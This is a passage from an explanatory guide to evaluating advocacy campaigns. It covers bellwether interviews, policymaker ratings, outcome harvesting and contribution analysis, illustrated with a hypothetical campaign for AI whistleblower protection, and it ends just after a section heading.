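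A comparison issue can remove some of them. In January the evaluator could choose an AI issue that none of the three groups is working on, such as who should pay for accidents caused by AI systems, and count its mentions in the same interviews. Suppose these rise from four to eight. Then interest in AI has grown generally, and whistleblower protection has gained only two more mentions than the comparison issue, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also guards against giving a group too little credit. Because each interviewee names only three issues, a budget crisis could push every AI issue off the list, and Group A might deserve credit just for keeping mentions of its issue steady.

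The comparison would not remove the effect of the scandal, which was about a dismissed whistleblower and so probably drew more attention to this issue than to any other. An extra round of interviews shortly before the story would help more. If a round in late April had found eight mentions, the May story could not have caused them. If it had found four, most of the rise would have come after the story. Evaluators can't predict scandals, but shorter and more frequent rounds make it more likely that they will have done interviews just before one.

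Public statements are dated, so they can fill gaps between interviews. In an evaluation of grants to reduce nuclear risk (MacArthur Foundation, 2021), analysts gathered about 1.7 million data points from more than 700 Twitter accounts of members and committees of Congress for 2016 to 2019. They measured how much attention nuclear issues received compared with topics such as health care and climate change, then studied about 6,500 nuclear posts in detail. An evaluator could count state legislators' posts week by week to see whether mentions of whistleblowers began to rise before the newspaper story. But politicians post with their public image in mind, and an official may work hard on an issue without posting about it.

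### Who answers, and how frankly

Bellwethers are by definition busy and important, and many will decline interviews. The MacArthur evaluation, though not a bellwether study, shows how hard access can be. The evaluators interviewed 77 of the 85 grantee representatives they contacted, but only 21 of the 40 government officials they identified. They found most of the officials through grantees, who could withhold a name if an interview might damage a relationship. Officials found this way are likely to be friendlier to the grantees than officials in general.

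Joelle Cook, an evaluator at Organizational Research Services, described similar trouble in two bellwether projects, one on library funding and one on education reform. Her team listed suitable people with its clients, but had to rely partly on whoever was available, because bellwethers had little time and public officials kept leaving office.

Turnover causes the most trouble when the evaluator wants to measure change. An election between rounds can replace half of the policymakers in the sample, and their successors may care about different things for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Interviewing the same people twice would avoid this if they are still in office, but anyone interviewed in January already knows what the evaluator is interested in and may name it in June because of that. A fresh sample, as in the example, keeps the answers unprompted but adds random variation. Drawing the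 same number of people from each category in both rounds makes the two samples more alike.

Courtesy can distort officials' answers, mainly in the second half of the interview. Once the evaluator has named whistleblower protection, few officials will say that they have never thought about it, and they can call the idea worthwhile without committing to anything. Promising confidentiality, as First Focus' evaluators did, makes blunt answers easier. An evaluator should still give the unprompted answers more weight than later expressions of support.

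### Rating individual policymakers

Bellwether interviews reveal little about particular votes. Coffman and Reed's policymaker ratings address this by using what advocates already know about each legislator. At least three to five advocates rate every member of a committee or legislature, either agreeing on a score or scoring separately and averaging the results.

The ratings use three scales. Support runs from 1 (no sign of favouring the policy) to 4 (a well-known champion who regularly leads on it). Influence also runs from 1 to 4 and depends on six criteria, including seniority, relevant expertise and membership of the majority party. Anyone who chairs a key committee gets a 4. The third scale records how confident the raters are, from 1 (a guess based on hearsay) to 3 (direct contact or a trusted source).

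For Group A's campaign, the ratings of three senators might look like this:

| Senator | Influence | Support in January | Support in early June | Confidence in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amendment's sponsor | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The committee chair | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| An ally of the trade association | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Coffman and Reed call for composite scores without fixing a formula. One option is to weight each senator's support by influence. The January average is (2×1 + 4×2 + 3×1) ÷ 9, or about 1.4, and the June average is (2×4 + 4×3 + 3×1) ÷ 9, or about 2.6. The average is useful for tracking a whole legislature. The individual rows are usually more informative, though, because the average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and because a committee decides by majority.

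The support scale gives a score of 1 to both active opponents and people who have never heard of the issue. If Group A persuaded the trade association's ally to stay neutral, which might be worth as much as gaining a supporter, the rating would not change. An evaluator could add a separate score for opposition.

*Measuring Political Will* (Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett) treats political will as a combination of a decision maker's opinion, its intensity and the importance they give the issue. The support scale mostly captures opinion and intensity, since legislators move up it by taking action. It can miss importance, because a senator may strongly favour a policy and still rank it twentieth among their priorities. The opening question of a bellwether interview is better at detecting importance.

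In the one application that Coffman and Reed describe, advocates for a state policy rated every member of both legislative houses each year, along with local leaders such as sheriffs and big-city mayors. The advocates and funders asked to keep other details private, so outsiders can't judge how well the ratings predicted votes.

The obvious weakness is that advocates are rating the results of their own work. Group A's staff want the scores to rise and may mistake a friendly meeting for support. An evaluator can limit this bias by collecting scores separately, adding raters from Groups B and C, and asking what action each change is based on. A scorecard of votes and co-sponsorships is easier for outsiders to check. The MacArthur Foundation commissioned one covering six Congresses, but it left out speeches, letters and other signs that a member was championing an issue. ORS Impact's *Nuclear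 Challenges* (2020) combined the scorecard with interviews and the Twitter analysis. It concluded that congressional engagement had improved mainly among a small number of members, a pattern that an average across all of Congress could have hidden.

### Debriefs after intense periods

Advocates have the least time to answer evaluators' questions in the weeks around a vote, when evaluators most want information. Innovation Network, a nonprofit evaluation firm, described this problem in an article for the Harvard Family Research Project. In 2006, with money from The Atlantic Philanthropies, it was studying a coalition for immigration reform. A compromise in the Senate had created a brief chance to pass a law, and hundreds of thousands of people were marching. The evaluators could sit in on meetings and read emails, but they thought it unthinkable to ask the coalition's leaders for interviews.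 Their records therefore had gaps, especially about dealings with policymakers and their staff.

Its solution was the intense-period debrief, a structured conversation held soon after a period of intense campaigning ends. The evaluator asks what set off that period, who decided how the organisation would respond, which parts of the response worked and what the advocates would do differently. The answers record what people inside the campaign saw and decided, including in private, before later events change their memories. Cabaj (2024), in *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting and Implementing Public Policy*, still lists debriefs among the tools for learning during a campaign.

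Innovation Network learned to vary the format. When the coalition was pressing for the Senate compromise, its members disagreed with one another, so private interviews were likely to produce franker answers. Later, when the members were on the defensive and more united, a group discussion worked well.

Group A would hold its debrief in the week after the committee vote in June, while its staff could still remember which senator's aide called after the newspaper story and what the aide asked for. The evaluator should date these accounts and file them with the group's January record. Because the staff have a stake in the result, the evaluator still needs to weigh their accounts against other explanations.

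### Mapping a system

Some advocates want to change how organisations work together as well as what a law requires. For these campaigns, an evaluator can draw a system map, which shows the organisations or people involved, the relationships between them and the changes the advocates expect. Coffman and Reed describe how Innovation Network used such maps with the aid organisation CARE, which was trying to improve how it collected and shared evidence about its own work. The evaluators used internal documents and interviews to map the system as it stood, the places where the project would intervene and the system afterwards.

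A map works like a theory of change but doesn't arrange the steps in a single line, so it can more easily show relationships that run in several directions. Evaluators use it to measure changes in who is connected to whom and how. Some add network analysis, which uses mathematics to describe the strength and pattern of the connections.

Group A's evaluator could map whom committee staff consult about AI safety by asking them in January and again in September. If nobody named an engineer in January and seven of ten staff did in September, staff would have a new source of advice that might affect later bills. The map would not show whether Group A's briefings or Group B's organising caused the change. Mapping would also be a lot of work for studying one amendment, and a foundation interested only in the June vote could leave it out.

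## Outcome harvesting, which starts from changes and works back

Bellwether interviews and policymaker ratings measure things that an evaluator chose before the campaign. In outcome harvesting, the evaluator instead collects changes that have already happened, planned or not, and works backwards to find out whether the advocate contributed to each one. In *Outcome Harvesting*, a guide funded by the Ford Foundation, Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012) compare this to forensic science, in which investigators begin with a result and look for what led to it.

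Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed outcome harvesting with some fifteen colleagues while doing their own evaluations. They took its central idea from outcome mapping, a planning method that Canada's International Development Research Centre published in 2001. In outcome mapping, a project's staff choose a few people or organisations they hope to influence and write down in advance what they expect, would like and would love to see each of them do. Staff then keep journals of what happens. Wilson-Grau and his colleagues kept the definition of an outcome as a change in what someone else does, but dropped the advance list.

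The definition excludes changes in attitude that haven't led to action. A legislator's new concern about whistleblowers doesn't count as an outcome until she acts on it, so the rise from three bellwethers to nine would not qualify by itself.

### The six steps

First, the evaluator, whom practitioners call the harvester, and the people who will use the findings agree on which questions to answer, how much detail they need, and which sources they would believe. Group A's foundation might ask what legislators and companies did differently between January and August, and whether those changes justify a second grant.

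The harvester then reads Group A's reports, emails and press coverage and drafts a short description of each possible outcome. In the third step, Group A's staff correct the drafts and add outcomes missing from the documents. Drafts usually go back and forth several times, because people used to reporting their own actions find it hard to describe somebody else's. The fourth step is substantiation, in which independent people check the descriptions. In the fifth, the harvester sorts the outcomes by year, objective or type of actor and looks for patterns.

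Finally, the harvester helps the foundation discuss what to do with the findings. Wilson-Grau and Britt think harvesters should offer points for discussion and seldom recommend a decision, because a funder must also weigh legal, financial and political matters that the harvester may know nothing about.

Practitioners vary the sequence. *Outcome Harvesting & the Emerging Intersections with AI* (Scheers, 2026), a set of slides by one of the method's developers, merges the second and third steps. *Outcome Harvesting within Changing the Way We Care* (Wakia and Safronova, 2025) describes a programme in five countries that tries to keep children in families rather than residential institutions. Its staff harvested outcomes continuously to monitor their progress and analysed them regularly, but substantiated them only in the third and fifth years.

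### A weak statement and a strong one

A complete outcome statement describes who changed what, when and where, why the change matters, and how the grantee contributed. Scheers gives an example from Mongolia, nearly all of which an outsider could check. In July 2018, the labour ministry brought 13 organisations of disabled people into the drafting of a chapter of its employment law. This mattered because the ministry had not previously involved them in drafting the law. The organisations had submitted a paper in May, and a partner organisation had met the ministry three times in June to ask for a drafting group, which it then helped to run.

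Group A's first attempt at a statement might read:

> Our report and briefings raised awareness of AI whistleblowers among key legislators and paved the way for a landmark law.

Nobody could verify this, because it doesn't identify a legislator, a date or anything a legislator did. After a few rounds with the harvester, Group A might produce this instead:

> **Outcome:** On 21 April, in the state capital, a senator on the committee handling the AI safety bill agreed to sponsor an amendment barring AI companies from firing employees who report safety problems to the state. **Significance:** She was the first legislator to sponsor such a protection, and the committee could not consider the amendment without a sponsor. **Contribution:** Group A published a report with draft legal text on 11 February and briefed two of the senator's aides on 9 March. On 2 April one aide asked for a narrower definition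 of a safety report, and Group A sent a new draft the next day. Members of Group B had also written to the senator.

The second version claims much less. Group A no longer says that it won the senator over, and the bill's passage would need a separate statement. The dates make a contribution plausible, which is the standard Wilson-Grau and Britt set, but they would be the same if the senator had made up her mind in February for some other reason.

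### Who checks, and what happens when a witness disagrees

To substantiate a statement, the harvester sends it to a witness who knows about the outcome and is independent of the grantee. The form that Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest asks how far the witness agrees with the description of the change and, separately, with the account of the grantee's influence. The witness can agree fully, agree partly or disagree, and can add comments. Separating the questions is useful because many people could confirm that the senator agreed to sponsor the amendment without knowing why.

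The grantee may nominate the witnesses, or the funder or the grantee's allies may choose them. For Group A's statement, the best-informed witness is the aide who asked for the new draft, but she has worked with Group A and may want to be kind. The committee's lawyer probably knows less but has less reason to be generous. Group C's lobbyist might be the most valuable witness, since she would like the credit for her own coalition and would give up some of it by agreeing with the statement.

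The number of outcome statements to check depends on how the findings will be used. Scheers defines substantiation as consulting independent people or documents about some of the statements, so that the whole set is credible enough for its intended use. A foundation that only wants to learn from a campaign might check a handful, while one deciding on a large renewal should check more. The harvester should draw the sample at random, because statements chosen by the grantee are weak evidence about the rest.

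Suppose the committee's lawyer confirms the date but comments that Group C had persuaded the senator in March to sponsor something, and that her aide then went looking for a text. Group A's statement is then incomplete rather than false, and the harvester could rewrite it to say that Group A supplied the wording for a decision the senator had already made. If the comments showed that the outcome had not happened, the harvester would drop it. When well-informed people see an event differently, Wilson-Grau and Britt advise recording each view rather than negotiating a compromise.

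### Two harvests that funders commissioned

Oxfam Novib, a Dutch aid organisation, commissioned a harvest of its €22 million global programme that yielded nearly 200 outcomes from 30 grantees (Majot, Richert and Wilson-Grau, *Outcome "Harvesting"*, 2011). *Outcome harvesting* (2026), a working paper from Causal Map, which makes software for analysing interviews and documents, reports that the evaluators tried to substantiate 112 outcomes but could not reach a witness for 46 of them. Witnesses fully supported 30 of the other 66, partly supported 21, gave mixed answers on 12 and disagreed with three.

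Witnesses disagreed in only three of 66 cases, but the evaluators fully confirmed only 27 percent of the outcomes they set out to check. Causal Map suggests that disagreement may have been rare because the statements were accurate, or because witnesses were reluctant to contradict the organisations that had nominated them. The evaluators did not collect data on how often witnesses disagree when somebody else picks them, which would be needed to decide between these explanations. The 33 partial or mixed results do suggest that witnesses were not approving every statement they received.

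The work also took a lot of time. The evaluators budgeted an average of 11.5 hours per grantee, and some grantees spent two to four times as long on it as the evaluators did.

In the second case, the funders chose the outcomes themselves. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative is a group of donors that includes the Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. Its members had given about $35 million to 40 grantees that wanted governments to publish the names of companies' real owners. In *TAI Evaluation of Beneficial Ownership Policy Outcomes*, Sabarre, Bruno-van Vijfeijken and colleagues (2021) examined eight policy successes, such as a public register in the United Kingdom. They interviewed 36 grantees and outside stakeholders, four or five for each outcome, surveyed 19 grantees and spoke to the funders. They checked all eight outcomes by sending the case studies back to the interviewees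 for correction, so the people checking the account had also helped to supply it.

In the Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Beneficial Ownership Transparency Retrospective Evaluation* (2021), grantees told the evaluators that the successes would have been impossible without the donors. One grantee also spoke of "a huge amount of luck", and the evaluators listed outside events that had helped, including the Panama Papers leak. The money may have been necessary but not sufficient. However, the donors had selected the eight outcomes partly because it was reasonable to assume that their support had made a difference, so the evaluators were almost certain to find that it had.

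Sabarre and colleagues acknowledge that studying only successes left the donors unable to learn from failures, that grantees may have softened their criticism of the donors, and that the study did not account for alternative explanations. They also left out other funders and the organisations those funders supported. Their report is good evidence about how the campaigns worked and what grantees valued in a funder, but weak evidence that the donors' money was indispensable.

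### Language models in a harvest

Harvesters spend much of their time reading documents and redrafting statements, and practitioners have begun to use language models for some of this work. Scheers thinks a model can find candidate outcomes in large sets of documents, suggest clearer wording and flag inconsistencies between sources. She thinks people should still decide what counts as an outcome, judge whether the evidence is strong enough and talk to witnesses.

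In one test, described in Causal Map's *A draft outcomes table* (2026), a model read 19 household interviews and produced 272 rows, each with an actor, a change, its significance and the project's contribution. Every row included a quotation that matched the interview exactly. The rows were less reliable as outcomes. Some described a service the project had delivered, and two people's accounts of the same change became two rows. The column naming the source interview was wrong in every row because of a design mistake. The model was given one chunk of text at a time, with nothing to identify the interview it came from. Nobody has yet reported how many of the rows a workshop of informed people would keep.

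Models can also conduct the interviews. Causal Map's *KLAR Outcome Harvesting AI pilot (DEZIM)* (2025) summarises a trial in which 19 of 39 invited people spoke to an AI interviewer. Their answers yielded 38 outcome statements, but only six were specific and verifiable enough to meet the method's standards. The evaluators kept the rest as leads.

A model could probably draft a decent set of statements from Group A's emails in minutes. This would save more of the harvester's time than the grantee's. It would not help with getting witnesses to answer, the problem that left 46 of Oxfam Novib's outcomes unchecked.

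### Successes, memories and the missing counterfactual

The method is attractive mainly because it finds results nobody planned. Suppose a legislator in a neighbouring state copies Group A's definition of a safety report into her own bill in July. None of the predictions in the group's January record concerns other states, so an evaluator who only scored those predictions would miss this result. Harvesting also works well for campaigns that change direction. Changing the Way We Care revised its objectives after almost five years, and its staff could keep collecting outcomes because the method does not depend on a fixed list of targets.

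The same freedom makes it easy to collect only successes. Grantees remember their victories and have little reason to tell a funder about anything else. Wilson-Grau and Britt tell harvesters to ask for negative outcomes and to warn grantees that a list with none will look either unbelievable or like the work of a group that takes too few risks. They add that this depends on an atmosphere in which nobody is punished for honesty. A foundation can't easily create one while it is deciding whether to renew a grant, but it could help by asking every grantee for at least one harmful or disappointing result. Group A might then report that two AI companies tightened their employees' confidentiality agreements after reading its report.

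A related weakness is that a count of harvested outcomes has no denominator. The Oxfam Novib evaluators asked each grantee for the ten outcomes it considered most significant, and they cautioned readers against numerical comparisons. If Group A harvests twelve outcomes and Group B five, Group A may only have kept better notes. Causal Map proposes sorting the outcomes by objectives set in advance, so that readers can see which objectives had none. A dated record of predictions, like Group A's from January, serves the same purpose.

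Harvests also rely heavily on what grantees remember, as do other reviews of grantees' own reports, such as the European AI & Society Fund's (2023) synthesis. Wilson-Grau and Britt reply that the people closest to a change know most about it, and that documents and outside witnesses can correct for their interest in the result. They concede that a harvest captures only outcomes its informants know about. It would miss a senator who used Group A's report without telling anyone. Harvesting every month or quarter helps informants remember outcomes, but it doesn't capture the ones they never knew about.

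A harvest's most serious limitation for a funder is that it does not estimate the counterfactual. Wilson-Grau and Britt regard the search for attribution as a mistake because an advocate is rarely the sole reason for a change, but that objection applies only to sole attribution. Causal Map found that the commissioners of three published harvests did not include a question about how much of the change was due to the funder. They may not have needed to know, or they may have chosen the method knowing that it would not measure this.

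In one of the three harvests, though, ActionAid Denmark's evaluator asked those involved in its tax justice programme to rate their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage, and the ratings clustered above 60 percent. Witnesses nominated by the programme's own people independently rated 18 of the outcomes. They gave a lower figure for only three, though one of those was 50 percent against the programme's 90. The ratings are hard to interpret because a person who writes "80 percent" might mean either that the outcome would probably have failed without the programme or that the programme contributed most of the effort.

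A harvester can get a somewhat better idea of what would have happened without the grantee's work by asking people outside its circle, including its opponents. The trade association's lobbyist watched the committee as closely as anyone and has no reason to flatter Group A. He is biased too, and might rather blame the May scandal than admit that a small nonprofit outworked him. But if he recalls that Group C was already circulating a text in March, the harvester can ask to see it.

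## Contribution analysis step by step

After an outcome harvest, the foundation might have a dozen statements, each with a plausible account of what Group A did. In contribution analysis, an evaluator examines one or two of the most important claims much more closely. The evaluator sets out how the grantee's work was expected to lead to the result, collects evidence on each step in that sequence, looks for other explanations, and rewrites the account until it fits the evidence.

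John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked for the country's auditor general, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. Public programmes were reporting results without discussing whether their work had caused them. A job-training scheme, for example, might report falling unemployment in a year when the whole economy was growing. A comparison group could help show whether a programme had caused a result, but many programmes had none.

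*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of 53 publications, describes how Mayne's ambitions for the method grew. At first he wanted to help managers make better use of monitoring data, and he thought comparison groups were the better way to establish cause. By 2011 he was arguing that nobody could isolate a complex programme from its surroundings, even in theory. Contribution analysis, he wrote, "builds a case for reasonably inferring causality" without a counterfactual.

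### The six steps, applied to Group A

Mayne explained his six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a four-page brief for an agricultural research initiative. The evaluator begins by asking a causal question. Mayne warns that "To what extent did the programme cause the outcome?" may have no meaningful answer when many factors affect the result. He finds it more practical to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference.

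Group A's evaluator might ask whether the group's work helped persuade the committee to adopt the amendment, and whether it affected what the amendment says. These questions need separate answers because one group can write a text that another group gets passed. The evaluator also agrees with the foundation on how much confidence is needed, and checks whether a contribution is plausible given the size of the programme. A report and a dozen briefings could easily affect the wording of an amendment, but would be unlikely to overcome determined opposition from a trade association by themselves.

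The second step is to build the theory of change, including the risks to it. Group A's January record supplies most of this, and the evaluator adds other possible causes of each result. Mayne separates results that a programme controls from those it influences directly or indirectly. Group A controls its report, directly influences the aides it meets, and only indirectly influences committee members it never meets. If people disagree about the theory, the evaluator should examine the links where their versions differ. Group C would probably say that the committee chair's support decided the vote, so the evaluator needs to investigate that too.

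Third, the evaluator gathers existing evidence on whether the activities and results occurred, whether the assumptions held, and how strong the other influences were. For Group A this would include emails, drafts, press coverage and the committee's records. Suppose the evaluator finds that the definition of a safety report in the adopted amendment is almost identical to the one in the draft that Group A sent on 3 April.

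The fourth step is to write a contribution story and look for its weak points. A first version might read:

> Legislators had held back because they lacked a workable text. Group A supplied one, a senator sponsored it and won over the committee, and the legislature passed it.

The evaluator then grades each link:

| Link | Existing evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Group A published a draft and briefed staff | Dated report and calendar entries | Strong |
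| The draft helped the senator decide to sponsor the amendment | Her aide's request for a narrower definition on 2 April; her agreement on 21 April | Moderate |
| The committee worked from the draft | Nearly identical definitions | Strong |
| The senator won over the committee | Group A's own account | Weak |

Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide for advocacy evaluators, suggests asking at this point where the team is least confident and what else might have caused the change. For Group A, the team is least confident about the group's influence on the committee vote. The newspaper story about the dismissed engineer came out shortly before the vote and might also have influenced it.

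In the fifth step, the evaluator collects new evidence where the story is weakest. Kane and Levine (2018), in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, recommend interviewing policymakers where possible, but first considering whether the interviews could harm the advocacy. A senator who hears that a group is taking credit for her amendment may be less willing to meet with it next year. Some policymakers also avoid crediting outsiders when they explain their decisions, according to the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*.

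Suppose the evaluator interviews the aide, three committee members and Group C's lobbyist in September. The aide says the senator already wanted to help whistleblowers, and that Group A's text let her act quickly. Two committee members say they were wary of the trade association until they read about the engineer. Group C's lobbyist says that in the first week of March, before Group A briefed the senator's aides, the chair promised to support some kind of protection. The lobbyist can produce a page of principles from that time, but no legal text.

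Finally, the evaluator revises the story:

> Group A wrote the definition at the centre of the amendment, and its draft helped a sympathetic senator decide to sponsor it. Group C had already secured the chair's support. At least two committee members dropped their doubts because of the newspaper story, not the draft, but when they did, the committee had a usable text. We are confident that Group A influenced the wording and fairly confident that it influenced the sponsorship. We do not know whether the committee would have found another text without Group A.

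The theory has changed along with the story. In January, Group A assumed that legislators lacked a draft and did not fear the trade association, but at least two did fear it. Mayne expects evaluators to repeat the later steps if important weaknesses remain. Other evaluators have since added a seventh step, in which the people involved use the findings to improve their work.

### Four conditions for a contribution claim

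Mayne's brief lists four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed to a result:

1. The theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people involved agree with it.
2. The programme carried out its activities.
3. Evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator has assessed other influences, and has either shown that they did not contribute significantly or recognised their relative contribution.

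Group A easily meets the second condition. It meets the first and third only after the evaluator adds the scandal and the chair to the theory. The revised story partly meets the fourth because it includes Group C and the newspaper, though it doesn't rank them against Group A.

The third condition requires evidence about the links between events, such as the aide's account of why the senator acted, as well as evidence that the events happened in the expected order. The fourth condition is also easy to meet superficially, since an evaluator can mention the scandal in a sentence without examining it further.

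How much of the chain an evaluator must check depends on what people already know. In what Mayne calls a minimalist analysis, the evaluator only confirms that the programme delivered its outputs and relies on the theory for the rest. This can work for vaccination, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccines produce immunity. Nobody has comparable evidence that briefing a dozen offices produces a law, so a minimalist analysis of Group A would be little more than a list of its activities. At the next level, the evaluator also gathers evidence on the results the programme influences directly. The most demanding level adds evidence on the later, indirect results, and the foundation's question about the committee vote requires this level.

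### What Mayne meant by a contributory cause

In Alliance Bioversity-CIAT's *Making causal claims* (2012), Mayne later explained what kind of cause he meant. When many factors are at work, a programme is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for the result on its own. It can still be a contributory cause, meaning a necessary part of a package of factors that together were sufficient.

Mayne drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. When a lit cigarette and leaking gas start a fire, the cigarette is not enough on its own, but it is a necessary part of the combination. The combination is sufficient but not necessary, because faulty wiring could also have started a fire.

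For the amendment, the package might consist of Group A's draft, the senator's sympathy, the chair's support and the newspaper story. If these were enough together, but would not have been without the draft, Group A was a contributory cause.

Group A's draft would still be a contributory cause even if another group had an equally good draft in reserve, because it was a necessary part of the package that actually produced the amendment. Yet Mayne describes a contributory cause as having "made a difference", and a funder who takes that phrase in its everyday sense could easily read a contribution claim as a counterfactual one.

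### Evaluations of advocacy that used the method

*Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, a 2017 brief by Kane, Levine and colleagues, is the best-known guide to using contribution analysis on American policy advocacy. It describes five cases, according to BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods. One concerned the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition seeking to reform American foreign aid, and PPD-6, President Obama's 2010 directive on global development.

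The evaluators asked how, and how much, the coalition contributed to the issuing of the directive, to its content, and to the main changes that followed. Separating these questions is useful because the answers can differ. For example, advocates may have influenced a directive's content even if the president had decided to issue it before they got involved.

Kane and Levine advise evaluators to state in advance what evidence would support or contradict each link. Evaluators should start with the people closest to the campaign, then decide which links and rival explanations matter enough to justify approaching policymakers. The final story should include the evidence against the claim. Starting with those closest to the campaign saves effort, but the first draft then comes largely from people who want credit, so the later interviews are important.

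Kane and colleagues concluded that the method is promising for advocacy because it makes evaluators think systematically about how advocates, allies, opponents and policymakers affect one another. They also found that it takes time, access to policymakers and considerable diplomacy. KFF's *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* gives a favourable verdict on the coalition in its headline, based on an evaluation covering mid-2008 to mid-2016. It is unclear whether that evaluation used contribution analysis. MFAN's own co-chairs presented the results, and saying that the coalition is "shaping" policy is much less specific than answering any of the three questions about the directive.

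An earlier evaluation, by Bradford and Tsui in 2012, examined a family planning programme that Marie Stopes International ran in Bangladesh. *Methodologies for measuring influence* (Tsui and Lucas, 2013) reports that the team mapped the theory of change and tested each link leading to the claimed result, greater use of family planning. The team found plausible links between the organisation's work and the country's family planning policies. Contribution analysis gave the team a clear way to test the organisation's theory and the strength of its contribution.

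But the method also discouraged collaboration. An organisation finds it harder to demonstrate its own contribution when it works in a partnership, so if it expects this kind of evaluation, it has a reason to work alone. If Groups A and B had written the draft together, for instance, the evaluator could not have traced the definition to either of them. Group A might therefore prefer to write its own draft, even if a joint one would have a better chance of passing.

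Tsui and Lucas add that the analysis left no room to acknowledge outside influences, such as a shift in public policy that helped the organisation's work succeed. The method is harder to blame for this, since Mayne's fourth condition requires evaluators to consider such influences. The problem with partnerships is more basic, because it arises whenever a funder asks what one member of a joint effort contributed. A foundation could reduce it by asking what the whole coalition contributed. IUCN (2023), a conservation organisation, avoids part of the problem by stating in its guidelines that evaluators should not use them to compare participants.

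Policy influence can also be easier to find in technical rules than in high-level politics. BetterEvaluation describes a study of two forestry research centres working in the Congo Basin. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national forest management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. As with Group A's definition, an evaluator can compare these texts with the research behind them.

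### Where the method is vulnerable

An evaluator can easily confirm the theory of change they began with, because staff help write it and then supply most of the early evidence for it. The danger is greater when the evaluator writes the theory after the result is known. In *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) found seven published health studies that used the method, six of which used theories of change developed retrospectively.

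Evaluators sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a briefing from a British higher education research centre, describes an evaluation of two European Commission programmes meant to get citizens debating European issues. After 21 case studies, the evaluators found that the programmes had started no debates beyond their own small audience. The programme managers strongly challenged the draft, so the evaluators had to find more evidence for several findings or reword them. Few managers would challenge a favourable draft as strongly, so an evaluator who waits for objections before rechecking the evidence will probably check negative findings more carefully than positive ones.

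A second difficulty is that "plausible" has no fixed threshold. Delahais, in *Contribution analysis*, describes a plausible contribution as one that is likely but not yet verified. Evaluators judge plausibility by considering what informed people think, whether similar programmes have worked elsewhere, and how large the programme was compared with other influences. The IUCN guidelines quote a common standard, that a "reasonable person" would probably agree with the finished account. But the foundation's programme officer and the trade association's lawyer may both be reasonable and still disagree about Group A.

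Mayne's answer was to set the required level of confidence at the start, based on the decision that depends on it. This helps, but evaluators still have to decide which evidence reaches that level, and one of the teams in Buetti and colleagues' review had trouble doing so. In a later paper, Mayne and Barbara Befani acknowledged this gap and recommended adding the formal evidence tests of process tracing.

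The most serious weakness in practice is that few studies examine rival causes in depth. Only one of the seven health studies included alternative explanations in its theory of change, and only two used a structured tool to look for them. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) describes evaluators who list too many rivals or too few, can't assess them in depth, and struggle to fit them into the final analysis. It also acknowledges that evaluators can rarely spend as much time on each rival as on the programme they were hired to study. This favours the programme, since an evaluator who interviews ten of Group A's contacts and one of Group C's will naturally find more evidence about Group A.

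Delahais notes that people sometimes call any evaluation built on a theory of change a contribution analysis, even if it doesn't follow the method, because the term sounds flattering. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reports that an internal review by the Bank's evaluators found that their colleagues underused the approach or applied it inconsistently.

### Structured searches for other explanations

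One remedy is to begin with the change instead of the grantee, as in outcome harvesting. An evaluator would first ask why the committee adopted the amendment, and only then whether and how Group A contributed. Delahais thinks this lowers the risk of exaggerating a contribution, though it doesn't remove it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026), which Delahais co-wrote, recommends the same order. Evaluators who follow the guidance keep revising the theory as they compare it with evidence and alternative explanations, until it explains what happened. That is sensible, but a theory that changes to fit each new fact can't be proved wrong. Keeping Group A's January version on file would let readers see how much the evaluator had to change it.

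Checking dates can rule out some explanations, because a change can't happen before its cause. The chair promised support before Group A briefed the senator's aides, so those briefings can't explain the promise.

Lemire and two colleagues proposed a more elaborate tool, the Relevant Explanation Finder, in 2012. The evaluator lists each possible rival explanation in a table, records its type and the level at which it operates, and grades its influence on criteria such as certainty, robustness and range. *Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care* used the tool to study why more women in a district of Burkina Faso were attending check-ups after giving birth. In Buetti and colleagues' review, both health teams that had used the tool found it useful but wanted clearer instructions. One team had difficulty telling an influencing factor, which helps or hinders the programme, from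 an alternative explanation, which could account for the result without the programme.

Group A's case shows why it is difficult to tell an influencing factor from an alternative explanation. The newspaper story was an influencing factor if it made committee members willing to use Group A's draft, but an alternative explanation for the vote if it would have led them to adopt some protection no matter who had written it. The same interviews may support either reading, so the evaluator has to ask members specifically what they would have done without a draft.

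Evaluators can also keep an evidence table that lists each piece of evidence, its source, its strength, and whether it supports or contradicts a link. Readers would then see both the aide's praise for the draft and the committee members' comments about the trade association. Another option is the general elimination method, in which evaluators list every likely explanation and try to rule each one out. Tsui and Lucas describe how Michael Quinn Patton's team used it to evaluate a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. The team reviewed hundreds of documents, interviewed 45 people, and considered competing accounts of what had happened.

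Every health study in Buetti and colleagues' review reported that contribution analysis took a lot of time and resources. One took seven months, and its evaluators thought eight to ten would have been better. A study that long could cost a large share of Group A's $200,000 grant. In *Replace Impact Evaluation with Contribution Analysis*, Ton (2024) therefore advises evaluators to concentrate on the links that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would be most likely to challenge. Group A's evaluator could accept the dated report as proof of publication and spend most of the budget investigating the committee vote.

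### What the finished story claims

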